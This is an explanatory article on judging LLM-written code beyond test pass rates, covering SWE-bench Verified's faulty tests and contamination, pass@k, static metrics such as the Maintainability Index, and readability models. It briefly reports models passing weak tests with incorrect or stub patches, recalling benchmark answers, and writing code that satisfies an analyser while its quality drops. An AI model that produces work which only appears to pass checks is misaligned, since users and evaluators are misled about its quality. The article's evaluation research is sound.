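# Judging LLM-generated code beyond passing tests with code-quality metrics and image similarity

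## What passing tests do and do not show

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write a large share of new program code. Researchers mostly evaluate this code with tests, which are short programs that call it with chosen inputs and check the results. A test suite is easy to run and gives a clear result, but it covers only what its writers thought to check. A program can pass and still be hard to read or change, or draw a chart that misrepresents the data. Evaluators have therefore added other measures, such as counting branches in the source code and comparing images, and they also ask people and other models to judge the output.

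### From tests to a score

In the usual set-up, the model does not see the tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and writes the rest. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

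Models give different answers on different attempts, so the score depends on how many attempts one allows. The standard measure is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. For each problem the evaluator generates n programs (at least k), counts the c programs that pass, and computes

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

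where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain nothing but failures. Suppose a model writes five programs for a problem and two pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For pass@2 there are ten possible pairs, three of which consist of two failures, so the result is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.4)², gives 0.64; Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

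The pass@k score depends heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure applies to a user who can pick the working program out of a hundred, which in practice means a user who already has the tests. For someone who takes the first answer, pass@1 is the relevant number.

Work on whole projects is scored by the resolve rate. The best-known benchmark for it is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real problem reports ("issues") from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and produces a change, or patch. Graders then run two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a proper fix. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, which guards against new damage. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which a patch passes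 both sets. The benchmark therefore covers small, well-described repairs to well-known code. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour.

### Why the scores no longer separate the best models

On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard with 97.00%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.20%. These scores correspond to 485, 482 and 481 solved tasks out of 500. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of such work, the standard error of a 97% score is about 0.8 percentage points, as large as the gap between first and third place. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

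Models have probably largely mastered small Python repairs, which could explain a near-perfect score. But a score of 97% is rather strange when many of the tests are faulty.

Correct code can fail a test. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for a task from the code checker Pylint import a function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a working fix that uses a different name fails at the import.

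That percentage comes from a sample of hard tasks and is weak evidence about the other 362. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave two language models the issue and the tests for all 500 tasks and asked whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail. Both models answered yes for 117 tasks, or 23%. On tasks with a known answer, the pair flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those with sound tests. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the disputed tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed; 61% now passed. This is an upper bound on the share of those patches that were correct, because looser tests also accept incorrect patches. When the same model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Even so, Brand and Denain's 2025 estimate that 5–10% of tasks were flawed now looks too low, and Epoch AI, which published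 that estimate, has the label "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The top-scoring model, at 97%, failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 102 of the 117 flagged ones. To pass those, it had to supply details that, in the judges' view, the issue leaves open. A model can guess such a detail, infer it from the surrounding code, or recall it from training. OpenAI found evidence of recall. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned `edit_only`, a parameter that the tests require but the issue does not ask for, and the approximate Django version that introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the task, for at least some tasks. Researchers use the term contamination for cases where a model's training data included the test material.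 It is unclear how much of the 97% comes from memory, because a good guess about a project's habits would produce the same score.

Other tests accept faulty code. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given test suite and "correct" only if it meets the actual requirement across the program's whole range of use. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, tried to measure the gap between the two by using language models to write stronger tests. Some targeted lines that the old tests never ran, and others targeted deliberately faulty patches that the old tests had accepted. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 passing patches from thirty leading systems, and the best system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. One task concerns how Django hands a PostgreSQL password to another program,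 which accepts only text. The original tests tried only a text password, so they passed 25 patches that break when the password is a number.

The systems in that study are older than the ones at 97%, and the exact share is debatable. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites lower figures from earlier work, 12.75% of 251 patches from one agent and an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems. New tests can also be too strict. Wu and colleagues warn that a difference from the reference behaviour is a reason to look closer but does not by itself prove an error. Yu and colleagues included a step to loosen tests tied too closely to the original fix, though it probably did not catch every case. There is still little doubt about the direction of the result, which also holds for small problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that when the EvalPlus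 project gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, pass@k fell by up to 19.3–28.9%.

A harder benchmark has not solved the problem. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as a replacement. In July a second OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. By then the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

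### What quality means beyond the tests

Better tests would fix part of this problem, but they still wouldn't measure whether the next programmer can follow the code. That matters in practice. When the research group METR had project maintainers review patches that passed the tests, the maintainers would have rejected many of them.

The 2023 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 25010, reproduced in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), divides software product quality into nine characteristics. The two most relevant here are functional suitability, which is whether the product does what its users need, and maintainability. The other seven are security, safety, reliability, performance efficiency, flexibility, compatibility and interaction capability. The usual tests address only one part of functional suitability, functional correctness,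 which the standard defines as the capability "to provide accurate results when used by intended users".

Maintainability is the ease with which the intended maintainers can modify the product, and it has five parts:

- modularity: a change to one component leaves the others alone
- reusability: the code can serve in other systems
- analysability: a maintainer can find the cause of a failure, or the places that a change will affect
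- modifiability: a maintainer can make the change without adding defects or lowering the existing quality
- testability: someone can design and run an objective test of whether the product meets a requirement

Kadam places readability, which the list does not include by name, under analysability and modifiability, together with naming, structure, documentation and idiomatic style, and this seems sensible. If a program's chart misstates the data, the program has failed at functional correctness, even if it passed its tests.

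### Two programs that pass

A small example makes the difference concrete. A scientist has measured three groups, with four measurements in each. The group means are 10, 12 and 15, and the standard deviation, the typical spread of single measurements around their mean, is 2 in every group. The task is to draw the means as bars, with error bars that show the standard error. The standard error expresses how precisely the data pin down a mean, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of measurements: here 2/√4 = 1. This is the reference solution, the trusted program with which evaluators compare generated code:

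```python
import math
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

groups = ["Control", "Low dose", "High dose"]
means = [10, 12, 15]
sd, n = 2, 4
error = sd / math.sqrt(n)

fig, ax = plt.subplots(figsize=(6, 4))
ax.bar(groups, means, yerr=error, capsize=4, color="steelblue")
ax.set_ylabel("Mean ± standard error")
fig.savefig("means.png")
```

Unlike the reference, the model-written Program A loops over the groups and draws one bar at a time, in orange, on a larger figure. All its values are correct. Program B is identical to the reference except for one line, `error = sd`, which omits the division by √n. As a result, each error bar extends 2 units above and below the mean instead of 1.

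In the reference chart, the error bar for the low dose runs from 11 to 13 and the one for the high dose from 14 to 16, so they do not overlap. In program B's chart, they run from 10 to 14 and from 13 to 17, so they do. A reader of program B's chart would be less sure that the two doses differ, and could not detect the mistake from the axis label, which still reads "standard error".

Suppose the tests check only that the program produces a figure with three labelled bars. Both programs pass, and with one attempt each, both have a pass@1 of 1. A useful evaluation should rank A above B. This is hard for similarity measures because B is much closer to the reference in its text and keeps the same colours and size.

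### The kinds of measure

Beyond the pass mark, an evaluator can choose among six broad kinds of measure.

| Kind of measure | What the evaluator does | Applied to the bar chart |
|---|---|---|
| Static metric | Computes a number from the source code without running it | Count the lines and branches in A and B |
| Reference-based | Compares the generated code with the reference solution, as text or as a syntax tree (the program's grammatical structure without its layout) | Measure how much of the reference recurs in A and B |
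| Image-based | Compares the rendered picture with a reference image | Compare the two charts with the reference chart |
| Behavioural | Runs the program, or has someone change it, and records what happens | Read the error-bar lengths from the figure; request a fourth group and test again |
| Model judge | Asks a language or vision-language model for a score | Show the model the code, the chart or both |
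| Expert review | Asks people qualified to accept the work | Ask a scientist in the field whether the chart is fit to publish |

Tests are a behavioural measure of code. Other kinds of measure differ widely in cost, from static metrics, which are nearly free, to expert review, which is the most expensive. This is why so much research tries to show that a cheap score can substitute for an expert's opinion.

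### How to tell whether a measure works

A score's validity is the degree to which it reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Researchers usually test validity by collecting human ratings of the scored programs and correlating the ratings with the scores.

Pearson's correlation, r, describes how closely the points lie to a straight line when one plots score against rating. With x for the scores, y for the ratings and a bar for an average,

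r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Pearson's correlation is 1 for a perfect rising line, −1 for a perfect falling line and near 0 where there is no linear relation. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it depends only on whether the two orders match. If a tool gives four programs 1, 2, 3 and 10 points and human readers give them 1, 2, 3 and 4, Spearman's value is 1 because the order is identical, while Pearson's is 0.89 because the tool's last score lies off the line. Only the order matters when choosing the better of two programs.

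Kadam cites a study of C# tasks in which the correlation between correctness and structural quality was 0.075. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.5 therefore accounts for a quarter of the variation, and one of 0.075 accounts for less than 1%. On those tasks, knowing that a program was correct was almost no help in predicting how well it was built.

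Where the verdicts are categories, such as accept or reject, researchers report agreement. Raw agreement flatters the judges when one answer is common. Two reviewers who each accept 90 patches out of 100, entirely at random, will agree on about 82 of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 90 patches, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two model judges in Aggarwal and Hu's study agreed on 91% of the tasks with known answers, which gives a kappa of 0.82. On all of SWE-bench Verified, which also contains borderline tasks, kappa was 0.61.

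The judges can agree often and still be wrong. Human audits had marked 112 of the tasks with known answers as too strict, and both models missed the same seven of these, which kappa counts as agreement.

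## Measuring complexity and maintainability from the source code

The oldest static metrics date from the 1970s. Four metrics appear in almost every study of generated code, and all are simple enough to calculate by hand.

### Four metrics on one function

This function counts the measurements above a limit in several samples:

```python
def count_outliers(samples, limit):
    count = 0
    for sample in samples:
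        for value in sample:
            if value > limit:
                count += 1
    return count
```

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. If the function is drawn as a graph, with a node for each step and an edge wherever one step can follow another, its complexity is edges − nodes + 2. A graph with eight edges and six nodes therefore gives 4. In practice, tools count decision points and add one, so a function with two loops and an `if` also scores 4. Radon, a free Python tool, also adds one for each `and` or `or`, each `except` branch and each list comprehension, according to *Introduction to Code Metrics* in its manual. It grades scores of 1–5 as A (low risk) and scores above 40 as F.

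Cyclomatic complexity counts every decision equally, however deeply it is nested. In *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, Campbell criticises this by comparing two Java functions. One sums prime numbers with a loop inside a loop, and the other turns a number into a word with a flat list of cases. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4, though the second is far easier to follow. Campbell's company SonarSource, which makes the analyser SonarQube, devised Cognitive Complexity to address this. It adds 1 for each break in the top-to-bottom flow, such as a loop, a condition or a jump to a label, and 1 more for each level of nesting around a loop or condition. A whole list of cases adds only 1. The prime function scores 7 and the word function 1. In `count_outliers`, the outer loop adds 1, the inner loop 2 and the `if` 3, for a total of 6. Only experiments with readers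 can show whether people find high-scoring code harder to read.

Halstead volume treats a program as a string of symbols. Operators are symbols that do something, such as `>`, and operands are the names and values they act on. With N for the total number of symbols and η for the number of distinct ones,

V = N × log₂ η

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick one symbol out of the vocabulary, so V is roughly the length of the program in bits. The result depends heavily on what counts as an operator. Tessl's package documentation for Radon lists only arithmetic, unary, comparison, Boolean and augmented-assignment operators (such as `+=`). By that rule, `count_outliers` has two operators, `>` and `+=`, and four operands, so V = 6 × log₂ 6 = 15.5. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) count every keyword and punctuation mark as an operator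 and every name and value as an operand. That gives 31 symbols, 20 of them distinct, and a volume of 134. The two volumes for the same seven lines differ almost ninefold, so volumes from different tools are not comparable.

The Maintainability Index combines volume (V), cyclomatic complexity (G) and the number of lines (L) into one score, where higher is better. The original form is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L

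With Radon's volume, the function scores 171 − 14.3 − 0.9 − 31.5 = 124.3. Microsoft's Visual Studio multiplies this by 100/171 to get a scale that ends at 100, which makes it 72.7. Radon uses the same scale and adds a term for comments:

MI = max[0, 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin √(2.4 C)) / 171]

C is the percentage of comment lines, which Radon converts to radians as if it were an angle in degrees. `count_outliers` has no comments, so its score stays at 72.7. With one comment line added, C is 12.5% (one line in eight), or 0.218 radians. The sine term becomes 33.1, and the index rises to 92.0. The function would have to be almost eight times as long to lose those 19 points through length alone.

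The square root makes the first few comments count most. A share of 3% already earns about 10 points, and the bonus peaks at 29 points when comments reach 59%. Tools also differ in the unit they use for the comment share. Like Radon, the code-metrics tool kimun converts the percentage to radians, but it uses 2.46 in place of 2.4. Another tool, big-code-analysis, uses the percentage in the sine without converting it, so in its version of the formula a comment share of 1% adds 50 points before any rescaling and a share of 10% subtracts 49.

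Radon's manual describes the index as "still a very experimental metric". Radon also gives its top grade, A, to any score above 19, and `count_outliers` scores almost four times that.

Of the two bar-chart programs, Program B scores better on both complexity measures, even though its error bars are twice as long as they should be. It contains no decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 1 and its Cognitive Complexity is 0. Program A draws the chart correctly with a loop, so it scores 2 and 1.

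### What Pylint and SonarQube count

Pylint and SonarQube instead compare the code with a long list of rules and report each violation, or finding, with its place in the file. Pylint has roughly 400 rules for Python and sorts its findings into conventions (style), refactoring (needlessly complex structure), warnings (questionable usage) and errors (probable bugs). For example, it reports `unused-argument` when a function never uses one of its arguments. SonarQube covers many languages and sorts its findings by maintainability, reliability and security. One of its rules flags functions with a high Cognitive Complexity.

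A longer program offers more places to break a rule. Researchers therefore also report density, the number of findings per 100 source lines:

density = 100 × (all findings in a group of programs) / (all source lines in that group)

Longer programs have more influence on the overall density because findings and lines are each summed across programs before dividing. If one program has 5 findings in 10 lines and another has 5 in 90, their combined density is 10 findings per 100 lines, while the average of their separate densities is about 28.

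### A profile of 65,663 programs

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) applied Pylint, Radon and SonarQube to 65,663 Python programs written by 73 models. The programs come from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming-contest problems, which has up to 1,055 tasks per model and ten answers to each task. They used only the first answer to each task. They averaged every metric by model and by difficulty, once for all programs and once for those that passed the tests.

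Models with similar pass rates wrote quite different code. They differed most in structure and maintainability findings, and less in reliability. There were almost no security findings, but this is weak evidence that the code is secure, because contest problems rarely involve files, passwords or databases.

Harder tasks led to longer and more branching programs. Among o3's correct solutions, the average rose from 12 source lines on easy tasks to 36 on hard ones, complexity rose from 5.9 to 13.5, and the Maintainability Index fell from 82 to 61. Pylint findings per program went up too, but findings per 100 lines mostly went down:

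| Model (correct programs only) | Findings per program, easy → hard | Findings per 100 lines, easy → hard |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 6.4 → 9.7 | 52 → 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 6.4 → 13.4 | 50 → 32 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 5.2 → 13.9 | 46 → 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 5.7 → 12.4 | 58 → 45 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 16.0 → 59.4 | 131 → 127 |

Nemotron has unusually many findings both per program and per 100 lines, so the length of its programs cannot explain them. For the other models, the choice of measure can reverse the ranking. On hard tasks, Claude Opus 4 had fewer findings per program than Qwen3 but more per 100 lines, because its solutions were a third shorter (27 lines against 41).

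When two models solve the same task, findings per program is a better basis for comparison than density, since a maintainer has to deal with the whole program. Density can mislead because some findings, such as a missing description at the top of the file, occur once however long the program is. Five such findings come to 50 per 100 lines in a ten-line program but 10 per 100 in a fifty-line one, which probably explains part of the fall in the table. Padding a program with harmless lines also lowers its density. Density is more useful for checking whether a program has many findings only because it is long.

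Correctness had no simple relation to static quality. On LiveCodeBench, the models that solved more tasks tended to write longer, more complex programs with more comments. Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval, where this tendency was weaker and the better models tended to have fewer findings. The relation evidently depends on the tasks, which are small and self-contained in both benchmarks.

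### Testing the Maintainability Index on two models

The same data allow a direct check of the index. On easy tasks, o3 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote programs of nearly equal length and complexity, but their average scores are 22 points apart:

| Average per program, easy tasks | o3 (high) | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical lines (statements) | 12.72 | 12.91 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 6.29 | 6.50 |
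| Comment lines | 3.61 | 0.02 |
| Maintainability Index | 87.34 | 65.12 |

In Radon's formula, the differences in length and complexity together account for about 0.2 points, so the rest of the gap must come from volume or comments. Volume could produce it only if DeepSeek's programs had more than a thousand times the volume of o3's, which is impossible at equal length.

The comment term is large enough to explain the gap between o3 and DeepSeek in the maintainability index. Comments make up 16.8% of all lines in o3's programs, or 29.3% when divided by source lines only. Radon's manual defines both ratios but doesn't specify which one the index uses. The first would give o3 a bonus of 21.8 points and the second 26.2, while DeepSeek's bonus is at most 2.4. The expected gap from comments is therefore between 19 and 24 points, and the actual gap is 22.

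This calculation applies the formula to averages instead of averaging the scores. Each further comment adds less to the score than the one before, so the calculation overstates the bonus when some programs have many comments and others have none. That may be why the gap among correct programs, 17 points, is smaller than the formula predicts. Multi-line strings, which Python programmers use to describe functions, add some uncertainty because Radon counts them as comments unless the user sets an option described in Radon's *Command-line Usage*. The results for a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, are still consistent with a bonus that levels off. It wrote more than three times as many comment lines as o3, and its correct easy programs scored 81 against o3's 82.

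So the 22 points arise because o3 comments its code and DeepSeek-R1 hardly does. Comments may well help a maintainer, but the formula counts lines, so a comment that repeats the code or is wrong raises the score as much as one that explains it. The two scores are therefore a poor measure of how well the programs are built. Radon's letter grades would not help either, because every average that Huang and colleagues list for their representative models, even on hard tasks, is at least twice the threshold for an A.

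### Human and AI-written functions

Without the comment term, the index mostly measures length. The largest paired comparison of human and AI code, by Improta and colleagues, shows how much this matters. They collected 787,562 functions in Python, Java and C from about 34,000 public repositories, then had three models write their own versions from each function's first line and written description. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C). All are far behind current models.

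The AI versions were about half as long. In Python, human functions averaged 12.8 lines and a complexity of 4.0, compared with 6.6 lines and 2.5 for the models. In C, human functions averaged 26.4 lines and the models' averaged 11.4. The models' code scored 7 to 10 points higher on the Maintainability Index in all three languages. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), described AI code as "generally simpler and more repetitive". The 2026 version warns against reading the higher index as better engineering, because short functions automatically score high, whoever writes them. The Python averages support this, since the difference in length alone adds 6.3 points under the index's formula, out of an actual gap of 7.9.

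Improta and colleagues then asked whether complex functions have more problems. They correlated each metric with the number of analyser findings, first directly and then with length held constant. The standard formula for the second step, with x for the metric, y for findings and z for length, is

r(xy, adjusted) = [r(xy) − r(xz) · r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

In human-written Java, the correlation with findings was about 0.49 for complexity and 0.55 for length. If complexity and length correlate at 0.77, a plausible value, the partial correlation formula gives 0.12 for complexity after controlling for length, close to the study's figure of 0.13. The same adjustment changed the correlation for nesting depth from about 0.49 to 0.15, for Halstead volume from about 0.49 to 0.05, and for the Maintainability Index from −0.51 to −0.01. For security findings, no adjusted correlation in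 any language exceeded 0.21 in absolute value.

This result is stronger than it looks, because the Java analyser has rules that flag high complexity, and two of these were among the four most common findings in human code. Complexity metrics still added little to a line count, even though some of the findings were themselves based on complexity. However, a finding is not a proven defect, and a correlation with findings does not measure maintenance effort. Holding length constant may also remove some real harm, if branching is bad for maintainers partly because it makes functions long. It is safe to conclude only that a complexity score adds little to a line count for predicting analyser findings, and the score may still be informative about other things.

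Totals can be just as misleading, because a single rule can account for much of the count. Human Python code had 429,247 findings and GPT-3.5's had 185,110, but 202,259 of the human findings came from one Pylint rule, `protected-access`, which flags the use of parts of a program marked as internal. Experienced developers often do this on purpose. Without that rule, the human total is about 227,000.

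Other comparisons differ on whether models or people write simpler code. Kadam cites one in which models wrote shorter but more complicated programs than the reference solutions, and another in which coding agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 open-source projects. These results don't really contradict each other, because writing a single function from a short description is a different task from extending a project over many steps. But a finding that AI code is simpler in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another.

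### Why unfinished code looks simple

Improta and colleagues suspect that the human functions were longer because they handled errors and unusual inputs that the models left out. They did not test whether any of the functions worked, so this remains a guess, though a reasonable one. Leaving things out improves nearly every static score. Here is an extreme case:

```python
def count_outliers(samples, limit):
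    return 0
```

This version is useless, but it passes any test whose data contain no outliers. Its cyclomatic complexity is 1 and its Cognitive Complexity is 0. With every symbol counted, its Maintainability Index without the comment term is 83, compared with 66 for the working version. Of the tools described so far, only the rule-based ones flag a problem; Pylint would report that the function uses neither `samples` nor `limit`.

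Empty or unparseable answers were common in the study. DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing for 19,612 of the 285,249 Python tasks, and an empty answer has no findings. In C, Qwen2.5-Coder had the fewest security findings of any author, but 16% of its answers were empty or impossible to parse, so the security scanner could not flag anything in them.

CQBench, the benchmark that Improta and colleagues built from their data, consists of 27,346 tasks on which the models' code had several findings. To select a task, they required at least two model answers that had three or more findings each and shared a type of problem. An answer counted only if its length or its Halstead volume was at least 10% of the human version's. This threshold is deliberately low and excludes only nearly empty programs. A three-line stub would pass if the human function had 26 lines, the average in C.

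A newer model did not show the same shrinkage. Improta and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 of the tasks. Its functions averaged 99% of the human length in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. Its code had 933 defect findings in total, close to the 947 for the human code, but 30% of its answers had at least one security finding, compared with 23% of the human ones. Depending on the language, 58% to 72% of the human functions, all from public repositories, had at least one defect finding, so a count for generated code means little without the count for human code.

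The filter doesn't check that a program works, so an evaluator should also separate the programs that pass the tests from those that fail. Mixing them can distort a score in either direction, as the LiveCodeBench data show. On hard tasks, Mistral-Large's programs averaged 26 lines and a Maintainability Index of 65. Its correct programs averaged 32 lines and an index of 52, so including the failures made its code look more maintainable than it was. DeepSeek-R1's failures were longer than its successes, and excluding them lowered its average from 48 lines to 42.

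Even among correct programs, a weak model's code can look better because the model solved only the easy problems, while a strong model's code includes solutions to harder problems, which are naturally longer. It is fairer to compare two models on the tasks that both solved.

The complexity averages in this study also need to be interpreted with some care. For Kimi-k1.6 on easy tasks, average complexity is 8.9 across all programs and 4.0 across the correct ones, but the average number of statements is 10.3 in both groups. A difference in how the two complexity averages were calculated seems a more likely cause than a few failed programs with extremely high complexity.

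### Where static metrics help

Despite these faults, static metrics remain useful, partly because an evaluator can easily apply them to hundreds of thousands of programs, including fragments that can't be run because the rest of the project is missing. No test suite or human reviewer can do that. Static metrics are also repeatable, since the same version of a tool with the same settings gives the same result. This is why Huang and colleagues state the versions they used (Pylint 3.3.5, Radon 6.0.1 and SonarQube 10.4).

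Individual findings are the most valuable output because each one identifies a rule and a line. A Maintainability Index of 65 doesn't show a programmer what to fix. A message that a function never uses its `limit` argument takes seconds to check, and in generated code it may mean that the code leaves out part of the request. Pylint reported this kind of problem 213,264 times in Qwen2.5-Coder's Python functions and about 27,000 times in the human ones.

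Findings can also reveal risks that ordinary tests rarely cover. In Python, the security scanner flagged DeepSeek-Coder's code 6,372 times, and the human code 267 times, for reading XML files in a way that can let an attacker pull in outside content. Some findings are false alarms. Improta and colleagues checked a random sample of findings from all their tools and found no systematic errors, but they did not estimate how often each tool is wrong.

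These benefits hold only if the code was not written to satisfy the tool's checks. In Kadam's experiments, sending an analyser's findings back to the model for correction reduced the number of findings, but a model judge rated the resulting code lower.

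## Measuring readability and checking it against human readers

Designers choose the formula of a static metric, but they fit a readability model to human ratings of code. People rate a set of snippets, a program computes features of each one, such as line length, and a statistical method finds the weights that best predict the ratings. The model can then score code that nobody has rated.

### From 25 features to three, and then to 104

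Buse and Weimer published the first such model in 2008. About 120 people, mostly computer science students, rated 100 Java snippets from 1 (unreadable) to 5 (readable). Each snippet held only three simple statements and the lines around them. Buse and Weimer averaged the ratings, divided the snippets into readable and unreadable groups, and trained a classifier on 25 features. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024) reports in its history of the field that the classifier put 80% of the snippets in the right group and had a Pearson correlation of 0.63 with the average rating.

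In 2011 Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu reached 83% on the same ratings with three features: the number of lines, Halstead volume and token entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a snippet's symbols are spread. With p for the share of each distinct symbol,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

When every symbol is counted, `count_outliers` has an entropy of 4.16 bits. Its 20 distinct symbols would give a maximum of 4.32 bits if all were equally common. None of the three features depends on what a name means, so changing `sample` to `q` throughout would not change the score.

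Scalabrino and colleagues tried to fix this in 2018 by using features of the text itself, such as whether the words in the comments match those in the code. They had nine students rate 200 whole Java methods, combined these ratings with the earlier ones, and built a 104-feature classifier that reached 85% accuracy.

### Features from a language model

Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, kept the old method but used language models to compute some of the features. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, and the surprisal of the symbol that actually follows is

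s = −log₂ p

A symbol with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Wang and Barr add up the bits for a stretch of code and divide by its length in bytes. A variable name that fits its context adds few bits, while a vague or misleading one adds more.

Five of the model's eleven features measure surprisal, for example at the start of each name or in the most unusual constants. Two use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces from text, to measure how widely the names and operations vary in meaning. The other four are conventional, such as operators per line and the length of the longest line. A linear regression combines all eleven, so a user can see how much each feature raised or lowered a score.

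The test used 1,100 rated snippets in six sets. For each set, Wang and Barr fitted the weights on the other five and computed Spearman's correlation between the resulting scores and the human ratings. They also asked current language models to score the snippets directly, and GPT-6.1 Sol did best.

| Rated set (number of snippets) | Posnett | Scalabrino | GPT-6.1 Sol | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
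| Buse and Weimer (100) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Scalabrino (200) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Dorn (360) | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Schnappinger (304) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| JetBrains (119) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MBJP (17) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The new model has the best average and is never far behind the best model on any set, but the average overstates its lead. MBJP, Wang and Barr's own development set, has only 17 snippets with two ratings each, yet it counts as much as the Dorn set, which has 360 snippets. Without MBJP, the new model averages 0.59, Posnett's 0.53 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.49. Wang and Barr also chose the eleven features after seeing all six sets, so no set was entirely new to the model. The older models probably had a similar advantage on the sets they learned from, such as the Buse and Weimer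 snippets for Posnett's model. About four-fifths of the snippets are Java.

Wang and Barr also ran a second test that didn't need ratings. They took 100 Java and 100 Python classes from well-maintained projects and damaged each in up to 13 ways, for example by garbling names, removing comments or inserting unrelated code. The new model gave a lower score to 94% of the damaged Java versions and 88% of the Python ones, slightly behind GPT-6.1 Sol at 96% and 93%. When only the names in the Java classes were made worse, Posnett's model gave a lower score in 33% of cases and Scalabrino's in 24%, even though Scalabrino's uses textual features. The damage in this test is much cruder than the differences between two reasonable programs, which may be why GPT-6.1 Sol does better here than on the ratings.

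Wang and Barr also tried twelve features that describe comments, which weigh heavily in Radon's Maintainability Index. None was among the final eleven features, and the best ranked 44th.

The surprisal features may bias comparisons between human and generated code. Language models tend to write code that language models can easily predict, so generated code may score well on these features whether or not people find it easier to read. The correlations in the table don't show whether this happens, because none of them compares human and generated solutions to the same task.

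### Asking developers and models about readability

Sergeyuk and colleagues tested whether the older readability models work on AI-written code. They had ChatGPT 3.5 solve small programming puzzles in Java and kept 120 programs that ran and had at most 50 lines. They interviewed 15 developers, listed 12 aspects of readable code that mattered to them, and had 390 programmers assess the programs on these aspects. The scores of four established readability models correlated only weakly with the programmers' assessments, and the programmers often disagreed with one another.

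The JetBrains set in the table appears to be this collection, with one program missing. The two older models score only 0.32 and 0.34 on it, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores highest of all the methods, at 0.60. This row is probably more relevant to judging generated code than the average is, although it covers only short programs by one old model.

Earlier language models did much worse. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoReEval, a benchmark of 656 snippets from the Buse and Weimer, Dorn and Scalabrino sets. Ten models scored the snippets from 0 to 20 under many combinations of prompts and settings, for a total of 1.4 million evaluations. With general instructions, the Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips. The models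 also rated 65% of the snippets as readable, compared with 44% for people.

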